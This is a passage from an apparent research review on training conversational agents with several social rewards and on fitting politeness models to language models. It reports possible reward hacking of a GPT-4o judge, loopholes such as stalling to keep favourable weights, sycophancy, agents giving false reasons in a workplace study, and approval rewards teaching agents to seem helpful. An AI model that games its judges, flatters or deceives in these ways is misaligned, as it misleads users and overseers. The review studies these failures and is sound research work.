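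Zhou and colleagues also had people play the 20 hardest tasks. People scored about 6 on goal completion and GPT-4 scored 4.85, but their relationship scores were similar. GPT-4 tended to concede too easily. When it wanted to buy something for $454, it sometimes opened with that price, so any haggling pushed it over its target. People opened at $400. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 proposed a compromise, while people tended to insist on their choice. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people.

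### Crediting each message after the conversation ends

SOTOPIA gives a whole conversation one score per dimension, so it is hard to tell which messages contributed to each score. Yu and colleagues turn these scores into a reward for each message.

They start with conversations in which GPT-4o plays both characters. Once a conversation is over, GPT-4o reads the full transcript and rates how much each of one character's messages contributed to one dimension, such as the goal. The rating becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the message's reward is

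reward = final score × contribution

In a conversation that scored 9 for goal completion, a message with a contribution of one third gets a reward of 3. GPT-4o does the same for the relationship and knowledge. Yu and colleagues then rescale the rewards on each dimension to a 0 to 1 range and average the three.

For the shift request, the rescaled rewards might look like this (the numbers are invented):

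| Message | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the colleague has planned for the weekend | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Offer to swap shifts | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Thank the colleague for thinking about it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

A learner rewarded only for the goal earns the most reward for making the offer, while one rewarded for all three earns the most for asking the question. The question secures nothing by itself, but it makes a good offer easier to find.

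The published formula leaves unclear whether the rescaling uses the lowest and highest rewards within a single conversation or across many. The final score affects the result only if the rescaling covers many conversations. Within a single conversation, the final score multiplies every message's reward equally, so rescaling cancels it out. A message from a conversation that scored 2 would then receive the same reward as its counterpart in one that scored 9.

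GPT-4o needs the whole transcript for its ratings, but an agent in training has only the conversation so far. Yu and colleagues therefore train a separate reward model to predict a message's averaged reward from the messages before it. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. It then writes 16 possible replies at a given point in a conversation, and GRPO updates it using the reward model's scores for those replies. The conversation doesn't continue from any of them, so their later consequences affect training only through the reward model's predictions.

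The method of assigning credit to messages had a large effect on goal completion. On a set of 14 hard scenarios, an agent trained by imitation alone scored 6.76. With a goal reward only, giving every message the full final score produced an agent that scored just 5.61. Giving all the credit to the single most important message produced 6.64, and dividing the score into shares produced 6.74. Only rating each message independently beat imitation, with a score of 7.21.

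GPT-4o's ratings of messages were also more useful when it could see how the conversation turned out. Without that information, the agent with all three rewards scored 6.69 instead of 7.81. It can be hard to tell whether a joke will ease the tension or fall flat until the other person replies.

### What the extra rewards added

Yu and colleagues trained otherwise similar agents on different rewards, which makes this one of the most direct comparisons of single-goal and multi-goal learners in conversation. Each agent talked to the imitation-trained model in the 14 hard scenarios, with ten pairs of characters for each, and GPT-4o judged the results:

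| Rewards used | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 0.00 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 0.00 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | −0.01 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 | 0.00 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | −0.26 |

The agent rewarded only for its goal kept its relationship score at 2.49. More surprisingly, the agent rewarded only for the relationship did just as well on the goal. In these scenarios, achieving the goal and maintaining the relationship seem to support each other, at least as GPT-4o scores them. The agent with all three rewards did best on the goal, but scored slightly lower on the relationship and on knowledge than the agents rewarded only for those.

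One of the paper's examples shows how a message can serve several goals. Two campers have one blanket on a cold night, and Naomi, played by the trained agent, wants Sophia to share it. Naomi acknowledges how good the blanket feels, mentions that she can stay close to the fire, and then proposes sharing. The sympathy and the practical detail make the request easier to accept.

Whether the rewards were well balanced is less clear. Results in the appendix show that the choice of weights matters, although according to the main text it has little effect. Doubling the weight on one reward lowered the score on that same dimension, from 7.81 to 7.05 for the goal, from 3.41 to 3.00 for the relationship, and from 5.53 to 5.19 for knowledge. Adding believability as a fourth, equally weighted reward cut the goal score to 6.30, below the score from imitation alone.

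With a weighted sum, putting more weight on a goal should normally lead a well-trained agent to do at least as well on it, but these results don't fit that pattern. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability interfered with the reward model, but they don't explain the other results. Large variation between training runs might explain them. Even the same agent with the same partner, GPT-4o, has a goal score of 7.17 in one table in the paper and 7.39 in another. If retraining adds further variation, some of the 0.6-point gain from the extra rewards could be due to chance.

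### The gain that people barely saw

Yu and colleagues also asked people to rate the agents' success at their goals. Four annotators from within the team rated 28 conversations for each training method, two annotators to a conversation, without knowing which method had produced it:

| Training | GPT-4o | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
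| All three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

Human ratings confirmed the benefit of the goal reward. People scored the goal-only agent 0.39 points higher than the older method, and GPT-4o scored it 0.37 points higher. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. With 28 conversations, an increase of 0.09 is too small to be strong evidence of a benefit. GPT-4o's scores were about 1.4 points higher than people's for the older method and the goal-only agent, and 1.9 points higher for the agent with all three rewards.

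The comparison is imperfect because the GPT-4o averages appear to come from the larger automatic test. Still, the agent whose training relied most on GPT-4o's judgments is the one that gets the extra half-point from GPT-4o, which is consistent with the agent having partly learned to do what GPT-4o scores highly.

The paper concludes that there is "no reward hacking", on the grounds that the gains persisted with five different judges, five different partners and human raters. Each check provides some evidence for this. All five judges scored the three-reward agent above the goal-only agent, by 0.56 to 0.90. But the judges are all language models and may share a bias, which their agreement can't rule out. The human ratings could have ruled it out, but they mostly failed to confirm the advantage of the extra rewards.

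GPT-4o's scores also correlated more closely with people's for the three-reward agent (0.87) than for the goal-only agent (0.75). This suggests that GPT-4o can judge which conversations went better than others. The correlation can't show whether its scores are too generous, though, because adding half a point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

Message length may be part of the explanation. The three-reward agent averaged 77 words per message, compared with 52 for the goal-only agent and 37 for the imitation agent. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence of richer conversation. However, a judge that rewards thoroughness would also score longer messages higher, while a person might find them tiring. Nobody has tested the effect of length by having the agents write messages of equal length.

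The agent also became worse at keeping secrets, which no reward covered. On the full set of 90 scenarios, its average penalty for leaks rose from 0.09 after imitation training to 0.61, and to 1.31 when the goal reward had double weight. Training on any one of the rewards alone didn't have this effect. Zhou and colleagues note that revealing a secret can build trust, so an agent rewarded for both closeness and persuasion might learn to confide too much. Since GPT-4 is poor at judging leaks and tends to be lenient, the real increase could be larger.

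Tests with other partners give stronger support for using several rewards. With DeepSeek-V3 as the partner, the goal-only agent scored 5.57 for its goal, the imitation-trained agent 6.00, and the three-reward agent 6.38. With Qwen2.5-72B, the goal-only agent again scored slightly below the imitation-trained agent, and the three-reward agent scored well above both. The three agents were nearly equal only with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on the goal reward alone may have taught the agent habits that worked mainly on the partner used in the standard test.

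### Weights that follow the conversation

Yu and colleagues' agent learns one reply at a time, with fixed weights. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on whole conversations and lets the weights change as the conversation develops.

After each message, a reward model scores it on six aspects. *Goal advancement* and *strategic positioning* concern the agent's aim. *Relational attunement* concerns how the agent treats the other person, and *persona consistency* concerns whether it stays in character. *Contextual coherence* covers relevance, and *turn quality* covers conversational form. For each aspect, the reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria suited to that moment, such as whether the message acknowledges the colleague's family plans. The score is the share of criteria the message meets.

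The reward model also decides whether the conversation is in an early, middle or late stage and sets the weights accordingly. Early on, coherence, character and rapport count most. The goal and strategy take over in the middle, and the end balances closing the deal with leaving on good terms. No aspect can have more than half the weight. The reward for a message is then

0.3 × (weighted average of the six scores)

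and the last message also earns a reward for the final outcome.

A simpler schedule, which Wang and colleagues wrote by hand for comparison, shows the effect most clearly. It lowers the weight on relational attunement from 0.30 early in a conversation to 0.10 late, and raises the weight on goal advancement from 0.10 to 0.30. A warm message that does nothing else well earns 0.09 at the start and 0.03 at the end.

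This design has two possible loopholes. The reward model receives the agent's latest message when it classifies the stage, so an agent might keep the early weights by continuing to make small talk. The per-message rewards are also never negative, so they add up over a longer conversation. Suppose every message meets 80% of the criteria and final success is worth 1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, succeeding on the fourth message gives a return of 1.75, and succeeding on the tenth gives 2.56. The turn quality score penalizes needless stalling, but it is only one of six scores.

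Wang et al. train with PPO, using a critic that estimates returns from each point in the conversation. When the colleague is about to agree, the expected return is high, so a clumsy reply gets a negative advantage. A reply that keeps the colleague talking gets a positive advantage if they were about to walk away, because the expected return was low. GRPO would compare both replies with the same group average, so the difference between the two situations would add noise to the updates. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, this noise builds up over a conversation.

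They tested agents on 259 scenarios from a benchmark built on SOTOPIA-π's data. Here the judge marks each goal as achieved or not, and it must find a line in the transcript that proves success. It also rates how far the partner's feelings towards the agent changed, from −1 to 1. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B with four different partners:

| Training | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
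|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 0.311 |
| Imitation | 47.4% | 0.292 |
| Sotopia-RL | 48.6% | 0.260 |
| SocialRL | 52.3% | 0.358 |

In this comparison, the model trained with Yu and colleagues' method achieved more goals than the untrained model but had a lower relationship score, even though a third of its reward was for the relationship. Much of the drop came with one partner, Qwen3.5-35B, where the score fell from 0.321 to 0.178. With the smallest partner, the score rose slightly.

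The fall doesn't appear on every test either. On the full set of SOTOPIA scenarios, Wang and colleagues' version of Sotopia-RL and their own method both averaged 2.18 for relationship on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 1.99 for the untrained model. Sotopia-RL also improved the relationship on AgentSense, a benchmark based on film and television scripts. The fall also comes from a rival team's re-implementation, so it is best read as a sign that the relationship gains depend on the partner and the test.

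SocialRL improved both measures on average for each of the four small models that Wang and colleagues trained on this benchmark. The weakest, Gemma-3-4B, gained the most. The share of goals it achieved rose from 30.5% to 52.3%, and its relationship score rose from −0.093 to 0.134. GPT-5.5, a much larger model without this training, still did better than all four, achieving 69.0% of goals and a relationship score of 0.388.

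### Which rewards did the work

Wang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method, using Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and GPT-5.5 as its partner:

| Version | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Full method | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Final outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
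| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| GRPO instead of PPO | 53.4% | 0.436 |
| Equal weights throughout | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Best constant weights found | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| Hand-written schedule | 60.4% | 0.487 |

In Wang and colleagues' test, removing relational attunement lowered goal success by only 1.5 points, but partners liked the resulting agent less than the untrained model. An agent can therefore keep most of its success while becoming less pleasant to deal with, and a designer who measured only goal success might hardly notice. In Yu and colleagues' test, by contrast, rewarding only the goal left the relationship unchanged. The two tests used different partners and judges, and Wang and colleagues' version without relational attunement still rewarded staying in character, so the results don't show how often training on a single goal does harm.

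Removing either of the goal-related rewards hurt goal achievement far more and also slightly worsened the relationship. Partners seem to have responded to more than niceness. For example, a colleague may prefer someone who makes a clear proposal to someone who is friendly but vague.

The evidence for changing the weights by stage is weaker. The full method beat the best constant weights by 2.4 points on goal success and 0.048 on the relationship score. But the hand-written schedule, which also moved from rapport to the goal, achieved slightly fewer goals than the best constant weights. The benefit may come more from the reward model adapting the weights to each situation than from the general order of rapport, goal and closure. Wang and colleagues ran each test five times and got very similar results, but they repeated only the conversations, not the training, so the results don't show how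 much a newly trained agent would differ.

Their worked example also needs careful reading. Ethan, the agent, wants Benjamin, played by GPT-5.5, to take his turns faster in a board game without feeling criticised. The untrained agent tells Benjamin to take his time, and Benjamin decides on his own to set a one-minute limit. The trained agent suggests a timer for Benjamin's next turn. Benjamin asks for ninety seconds, Ethan agrees, and Benjamin later invites Ethan to nudge him if he slows down again. The judge gave both versions 0.6 for the relationship but counted only the trained agent's goal as achieved.

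However, Benjamin's opening lines differ between the two conversations. In the trained agent's version, he has already told Ethan to call a timer if he stalls, so Ethan is accepting an invitation. The players got a time limit in both versions. The trained agent did better at turning an offhand remark into an agreement. That is a useful skill, but one chosen example can't show how reliably the agent does this.

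To check the automatic scores, three people rated 100 conversations. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the judge's scores for the goal and 0.95 for the relationship. For 497 individual messages, the correlation with the reward model was 0.82. These correlations are much higher than GPT-4's in the original SOTOPIA study. But Wang and colleagues report only correlations, which would not reveal extra generosity towards one agent, as seen in Yu and colleagues' ratings. Separate human averages for the trained and untrained agents would have been more informative.

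### Giving too much away

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes compromise too much, respond rigidly to unexpected moves and lose track of very long conversations. They don't measure how often the agents over-compromise, but some of their results fit the description. These are the scores against GPT-5.5 in the hard SOTOPIA scenarios, where goals run from 0 to 10 and relationships from −5 to 5:

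| Model | Goal, before → after | Relationship, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.18 → 5.54 | 2.49 → 2.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58 → 5.94 | −0.07 → 0.26 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 6.71 → 6.77 | 1.99 → 2.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.05 → 6.22 | −0.12 → 0.39 |

After training, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B were better liked but less successful at their goals. Before training, both had fairly high goal scores but didn't improve the relationship, so they may have been pushing hard and then learned to push less. Qwen2.5-7B started out agreeable and unsuccessful, and it changed in the opposite direction. The same rewards seem to move different models towards a similar balance, and whether that counts as over-compromise depends on how much the goal mattered.

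As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the goal that the agent must not bargain away. For example, a buyer could be as friendly as it liked as long as it paid no more than $80. A single weighted sum can't express this kind of constraint in general, so the training method would need to change as well as the weights.

### Reading people and moving them

Both methods reward an agent based on a judge's assessment of a conversation. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* avoids some of the judge's subjectivity by using games with hidden roles, where the program has a record of each player's true role. In Werewolf, for example, villagers try to vote out the players who are secretly wolves.

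The agent privately lists the players it suspects, and its reward for inferring others' roles depends on how well that list matches the real wolves. It also states what it wants the others to do, and a separate influence reward depends on whether they then vote that way.

Rewarding only the final win worked badly. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training and then fell to about 0.38. A player can reason well and still lose because of a teammate's mistake, so the result gives little information about any one message. Wang and colleagues' agent had the same trouble when rewarded only for the outcome, except when it played the Assassin in Avalon. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying one particular player, so success depends largely on a single judgement. In that role the agent improved steadily while saying less and less during the game.

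Trying to influence other players can do harm when a model reads them poorly. Before any training, the researchers instructed models playing villagers to form explicit suspicions, to plan their influence, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 30% when told only to form suspicions, and 34% with both instructions. When told only to plan its influence, it won 12%, presumably because it rallied the others against innocent players. The influence instruction alone helped other models, though.

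Training on both rewards together raised the villagers' win rate in nine-player Werewolf from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained villagers also won between 72% and 96% of games against nine different models playing the wolves. In blind ratings of complete games on a five-point scale, the score for strategy rose from 1.21 to 2.38, but the score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00. The paper attributes these ratings to invited human participants, but it also mentions an overlap between the "scalable evaluator" and a model that played in some of the games, which suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

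Neither reward depends on whether the other players would want to play with the agent again, but this hardly matters because the game ends with the vote.

### Meeting the same person again

The SOTOPIA experiments share this limitation to some extent, because each test covers one conversation. If the agent promises to return a favour and never does, its relationship score doesn't change. The partners are also models that don't learn from one conversation to the next.

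Goel and Zhu's Lifelong-SOTOPIA (2025) addresses part of this problem. Wang and colleagues say it extends evaluation to long-term relationships across several scenarios, but they tested their own agents only on single conversations. Training for repeated meetings would also need a later reward, such as one based on whether the colleague agrees to the next request, and a discount factor high enough for that reward to influence what the agent learns. SocialRL's discount factor is 0.95 per message, so a favour returned 50 messages later keeps only 8% of its value.

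## Working out which goals a speaker is weighing

In SocialRL, the weight of each goal during training is known. An observer of a finished agent or a person has to infer the weights only from what the speaker says.

To infer a speaker's goals, a listener has to assume something about how speakers with different goals would talk. Suppose Ann tells Bob that his poem was amazing, and a bystander knows that it was dreadful. Suppose also that a speaker who only wanted to be kind would say this 60% of the time, and one who only wanted to inform would say it 1% of the time (both figures are invented). The remark then favours kindness over informing by 60 to 1. Bob has a harder problem, because he doesn't know how good his poem was. Ann may be trying to be kind, or the poem may be amazing, so he has to infer its quality and her goals together.

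### Three goals behind a polite remark

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a model of a speaker who anticipates this reasoning. Their earlier paper, *Talking with tact*, balanced kindness against giving accurate information. The 2020 model adds a third goal, which is to be seen as having a certain mix of the other two. Ann gives each possible remark u the utility

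U(u) = a × ln P(s | u) + b × E[V(s) | u] + c × ln P(φ | u) − cost(u)

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. The first term, the *informational* one, increases with the probability Bob gives to the poem's true quality, s, after hearing the remark. The *social* term is the quality Bob then expects his poem to have, whether or not he is right. The *presentational* term depends on what he concludes about Ann's motives, where φ is the mix she wants him to see, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. Longer remarks carry a larger penalty.

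Ann picks each remark with a probability proportional to exp(αU), so she doesn't always choose the best one. A higher α makes her choices more consistent.

Suppose the poem deserves one heart on a scale from zero to three. A code reconstruction of *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* includes the results of a word-meaning test in which 45 of 49 people accepted "bad" as a description of one-heart work, and 26 accepted "terrible". "It wasn't terrible" is therefore about half true of this poem, and "it wasn't bad" is nearly false. These invented scores roughly follow that pattern:

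| Remark | Informs | Is kind | Seems both | Informs + is kind | Informs + seems both | Is kind + seems both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was bad | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| It was amazing | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| It wasn't bad | 0 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| It wasn't terrible | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

If any one of the three goals has zero weight, "It wasn't terrible" never ranks first, however the other two are weighted. With a weight of one third on each goal and α at 4, Ann says it 63% of the time.

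### What people say about a bad poem

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States, recruited online. Each read 12 short scenarios, such as one where Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. The scenarios covered every combination of four true ratings and three goals for Ann: giving accurate feedback, making Bob feel good, or both. Participants chose what she would say by combining "it was" or "it wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

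When the work was bad, people used more negation if Ann had both goals than if she had only one of them. Nobody had told them that Ann cared how she came across. The researchers added that goal to the model to explain the indirectness, then registered their analysis before running this experiment.

They compared the full model with versions that had fewer goals. A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, averaged over all the settings each model allows, so it penalises a model that could fit almost anything. Negative logarithms here favour the full model:

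| Goals in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, social, presentational | 97% | – |
| Informational, presentational | 96% | −11 |
| Informational, social | 92% | −25 |
| Informational | 83% | −275 |
| Social, presentational | 23% | −864 |
| Presentational | 23% | −874 |
| Social | 22% | −886 |

The full model explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the runner-up, although the two differed by only one point in variance explained. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "it wasn't terrible" and "it wasn't bad" when a speaker with both goals described the worst work.

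The full model's best estimates of the weights were:

| Ann's goal | Informational | Social | Presentational | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give accurate feedback | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Make Bob feel good | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Taken literally, the model favored by the Bayes factors implies that a speaker trying to be both honest and kind gives Bob's feelings a weight of 0.11 and gives about five times as much to how she comes across (the presentational goal). But the estimate depends heavily on which goals the model includes. For the same answers, the version without the presentational goal gives Bob's feelings a weight of 0.46, and the runner-up gives them no weight while still explaining 96% of the variance. The Bayes factors are a good reason to prefer 0.11 to those two figures, but they can't rule out a fourth goal that wasn't in the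 comparison.

### Language models in Ann's place

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave the same situations to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For each company, they compared a model that answered without explicit reasoning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o) with a newer one on a low or medium reasoning budget (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini). The models chose among the eight remarks, with true quality now on a scale of one to five stars. The researchers asked what a third person would say, what "you" would say or what "I" should say. In some prompts they gave no goal, and in others they told the model to be informative, to make someone feel good, or to do both.

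When the prompt gave no goal, the reasoning models projected more informativeness than the models without reasoning, with a φ about 0.2 higher. Raising the reasoning budget from low to medium made no clear difference. The weight on information also rose in the Anthropic and OpenAI families, but not significantly in Google's.

Instructions moved the models' weights in the expected directions, and much further than they moved people's. The prompt to make someone feel good lowered the weight on information and shifted φ sharply towards kindness, but the extra weight went mainly to the presentational goal rather than the social one. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. On their reading, the models' replies were aimed more at looking kind than at making the listener feel good.

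That reading relies on a small difference in the data. According to Yoon and colleagues' analysis, a speaker who wants to seem kind and a speaker who is kind both favour exaggerated praise, but the first favours it more strongly. The fit therefore has to separate the two motives by the degree of exaggeration across eight fixed phrases. The models were also following an instruction to please. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing models trained to be sycophantic, which would show whether the pattern identifies unprompted flattery.

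They checked the fitted weights on answers held out from the fitting. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The fitted weights clearly improve the predictions, but random weights do well enough to suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the meanings of the words.

### How the weights move during training

Outsiders cannot tell which stage of a closed model's training produced a goal's weight, so Murthy and colleagues trained open models and fitted the politeness model to their responses at regular intervals during training. They started with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and used two sets of preference data. UltraFeedback is synthetic and rewards truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each combination of model and dataset with PPO and with direct preference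 optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on the listener's feelings, as their contents would suggest. But Qwen kept a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama, whichever data or algorithm the researchers used.

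PPO and DPO gave similar results except on φ. PPO brought φ to about 0.7 for all four combinations of model and data, while DPO brought it almost to 1 for Qwen. The comparison may understate the influence of data and algorithm, because training made one pass through the data and PPO's reward model was trained partly on both datasets. For a designer who hopes to set a trade-off through preference data, the choice of starting model seems at least as important as the choice of data.

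### Honesty against helpfulness

Speakers may depart from the truth to be helpful as well as to be kind. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, cast models as tour guides who advise tourists on choosing mushrooms. Only the guide knows what each colour and texture is worth, and a mushroom's value is the sum of the two. If spots are worth 1, saying that they are worth 2 is false but steers the tourist towards better mushrooms, while saying truthfully that red is worth 0 may not help at all.

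A fitted weight λ ranges from 0, for a guide that considers only truth, to 1, for a guide that considers only the tourist's result. When the models acting as guides could choose among 30 statements, writing out their reasoning first raised λ from 0.68 to 0.90 for Llama 2's chat model and from 0.50 to 0.85 for Mixtral's. GPT-4's λ barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.32.

GPT-4 was truthful every time and usually helpful too, because a statement that was both was nearly always available. Guides with a range of λ values would have made the same choices, so GPT-4's figure doesn't mean that it gave up a third of its honesty. To measure the trade-off, an experimenter has to create cases where the goals conflict.

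The second experiment offered one statement and asked whether the guide would say it or stay silent. The versions of Mixtral and Llama 2 not trained on human feedback put helpfulness first, while the versions trained on it were more balanced. By default, GPT-4 Turbo refused to say anything false. When told to focus on helpfulness and allowed to reason first, it accepted some false statements, more often when they were more helpful.

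These models are old, and more recent work finds the opposite effect of reasoning. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning consistently made several families of models more honest in moral dilemmas where honesty had a downside. The two results may not conflict, because the dilemmas differ. A guide's falsehood benefits the listener, so thinking harder about the listener can be a reason to lie. Murthy and colleagues' finding on informativeness fits the newer result better. None of the three results supports a general rule that reasoning makes models more or less honest.

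### When different goals produce the same words

Many combinations of goals and weights can predict the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind won't show which combination produced it. GPT-4's λ is one example of this problem.

The estimated weights also depend on the units used to measure the listener's feelings. Suppose a speaker weighs information and kindness equally, with α at 4. If a researcher instead assumes that each heart is worth twice as much to the listener, a weight of two thirds on information and an α of 3 predict exactly the same choices. Comparing two speakers' weights is therefore meaningful only if the same scale of feelings suits both. Murthy and colleagues' comparison of models with people has this weakness, since the people rated work in hearts and the models in stars.

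Small modelling choices other than the goals can also affect whether the model yields its best-known prediction, that a speaker with both goals prefers "it wasn't terrible" to "it was terrible" for the worst poem. The code reconstruction used the raw shares of people who accepted each word, whereas Yoon and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about word meanings, and it used a coarser scale for φ. With these changes, it didn't establish that preference, though this doesn't refute the original fit.

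A speaker may also be bad at pursuing its goals. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) tested models as advisers that gain if the user overestimates a number. In theory, a self-interested adviser in such a game gives only a vague range. The models instead reported nearly the exact number plus a constant exaggeration, and it made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or the adviser's own payoff. A method that assumes near-optimal choices would infer the wrong goals from this behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences separately from flaws in choosing, such as randomness and discounting of the future. This helps if the speaker's flaws are of the kinds included in the model.

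A speaker can also hide its goals. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) has agents assign tasks on behalf of employees in a simulated company. Private messages show that two data scientists, Alice and Carol, each refuse to work with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them has to. Another agent keeps asking for reasons, and Alice's agent can invent one, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or accept the work with Bob.

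Of 140 agents built on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. Some presented the other task as a better fit for Alice, although she had told a colleague that she was unprepared for it. Someone reading only the public channel would conclude that these agents cared about matching skills to tasks. The share that disclosed the real reason fell from 71% with no instruction about confidentiality to 1% with a strong instruction. A confidentiality weight fitted to this behaviour would therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that models' priorities depend on how researchers elicit them.

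Reading the agent's private reasoning is of limited help. Taraz and colleagues found agents that acknowledged evidence against a claim but still concluded that the claim wasn't false. Yuan and colleagues found that written reasoning often predicted the final answer poorly. Using another language model as the observer is also risky. *TactfulToM* (2025) found that models could spot a white lie from an explicit contradiction but struggled to work out the kind motive behind it, especially without multiple-choice answers.

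### From a fitted weight to a working goal

Even if one set of weights predicted an agent's choices almost perfectly, the agent might not be pursuing those goals in any wider sense. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven language models. They fitted a ranking for each model from its repeated choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and the ranking predicted 94% of the model's choices on new pairs.

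The models then did writing and translation tasks after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. If the rankings reflected goals that affect behavior, a model should have tried harder for an outcome it ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

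The models could produce better work, and when the prompt urged them to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes also had some effect, because models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful. The rankings consistently described how the models answered one kind of question, but they didn't carry over to effort. A model that reliably picks "it wasn't terrible" might similarly show no concern for the listener's feelings in a task that doesn't ask for a remark. The politeness experiments can't settle this because they all use a short list of phrases, and people in open conversation have many other ways to be tactful.

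A model's internal activity offers a different kind of evidence. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses requests that set two values against each other, such as honesty and helpfulness, and keeps the request fixed while the system prompt changes which value has priority. The aim is to read the priority from the internal activity and to steer it by changing that activity. If altering an internal signal for honesty changed what the model said across many unrelated tasks, that would be much better evidence of a goal than a good fit to its choices among eight remarks.

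## Approval as a reward, and how it changes what is learned over time

Fitted weights describe how a speaker trades off its goals at one point in time. An agent rewarded with approval may change that trade-off from one meeting to the next as it learns what gets it thanked.

Suppose the shift agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the colleague thanks it. The designer hopes this will make the agent helpful. But the agent doesn't read the reward as an instruction. The reward only strengthens whatever came before it, so what the agent ends up pursuing depends on what predicted the reward. Here is an invented record of twelve meetings:

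| Meetings | Agent helped | Agent seemed helpful | Colleague thanked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |

The agent received thanks in eight of the ten meetings where it helped and in all ten where it seemed helpful. Seeming helpful predicts thanks better than helping does, so a good learner will aim to seem helpful, although nobody intended to reward pretence.

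Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same distinction for brains in *Social drives 1* (2025). He uses "reward" to mean a signal inside the brain, so when a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating causes, not the cheese. A *desire* is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and has therefore come to seem good in itself. Brains keep learning, so a desire that stops predicting reward fades. A language model released with fixed parameters has no such correction, so if it learned to flatter in training, it will keep flattering users who dislike flattery.

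In another of Byrnes's examples, someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following the rules, which would give it no reason to follow them when nobody is looking.

### From one thank-you to a reputation

In its first few meetings, the shift agent learns which messages please the colleague. Warm greetings work, and so do offers to swap.

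Next, the agent learns what to leave out. Suppose it once pointed out a mistake in the colleague's overtime claim, and the colleague was annoyed. The agent raises such things less often, and eventually stops. It then can't discover that the colleague would now welcome the correction, so it can keep avoiding the subject after the displeasure has passed.

Over a longer period, the agent may also learn to protect its standing. Suppose a colleague who thinks well of the agent thanks it at 80% of meetings, and one who doesn't thanks it at 40%. If these opinions last, a good one brings an extra 0.4 per meeting from the next meeting onwards, which adds this much to the return:

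0.4 × γ / (1 − γ)

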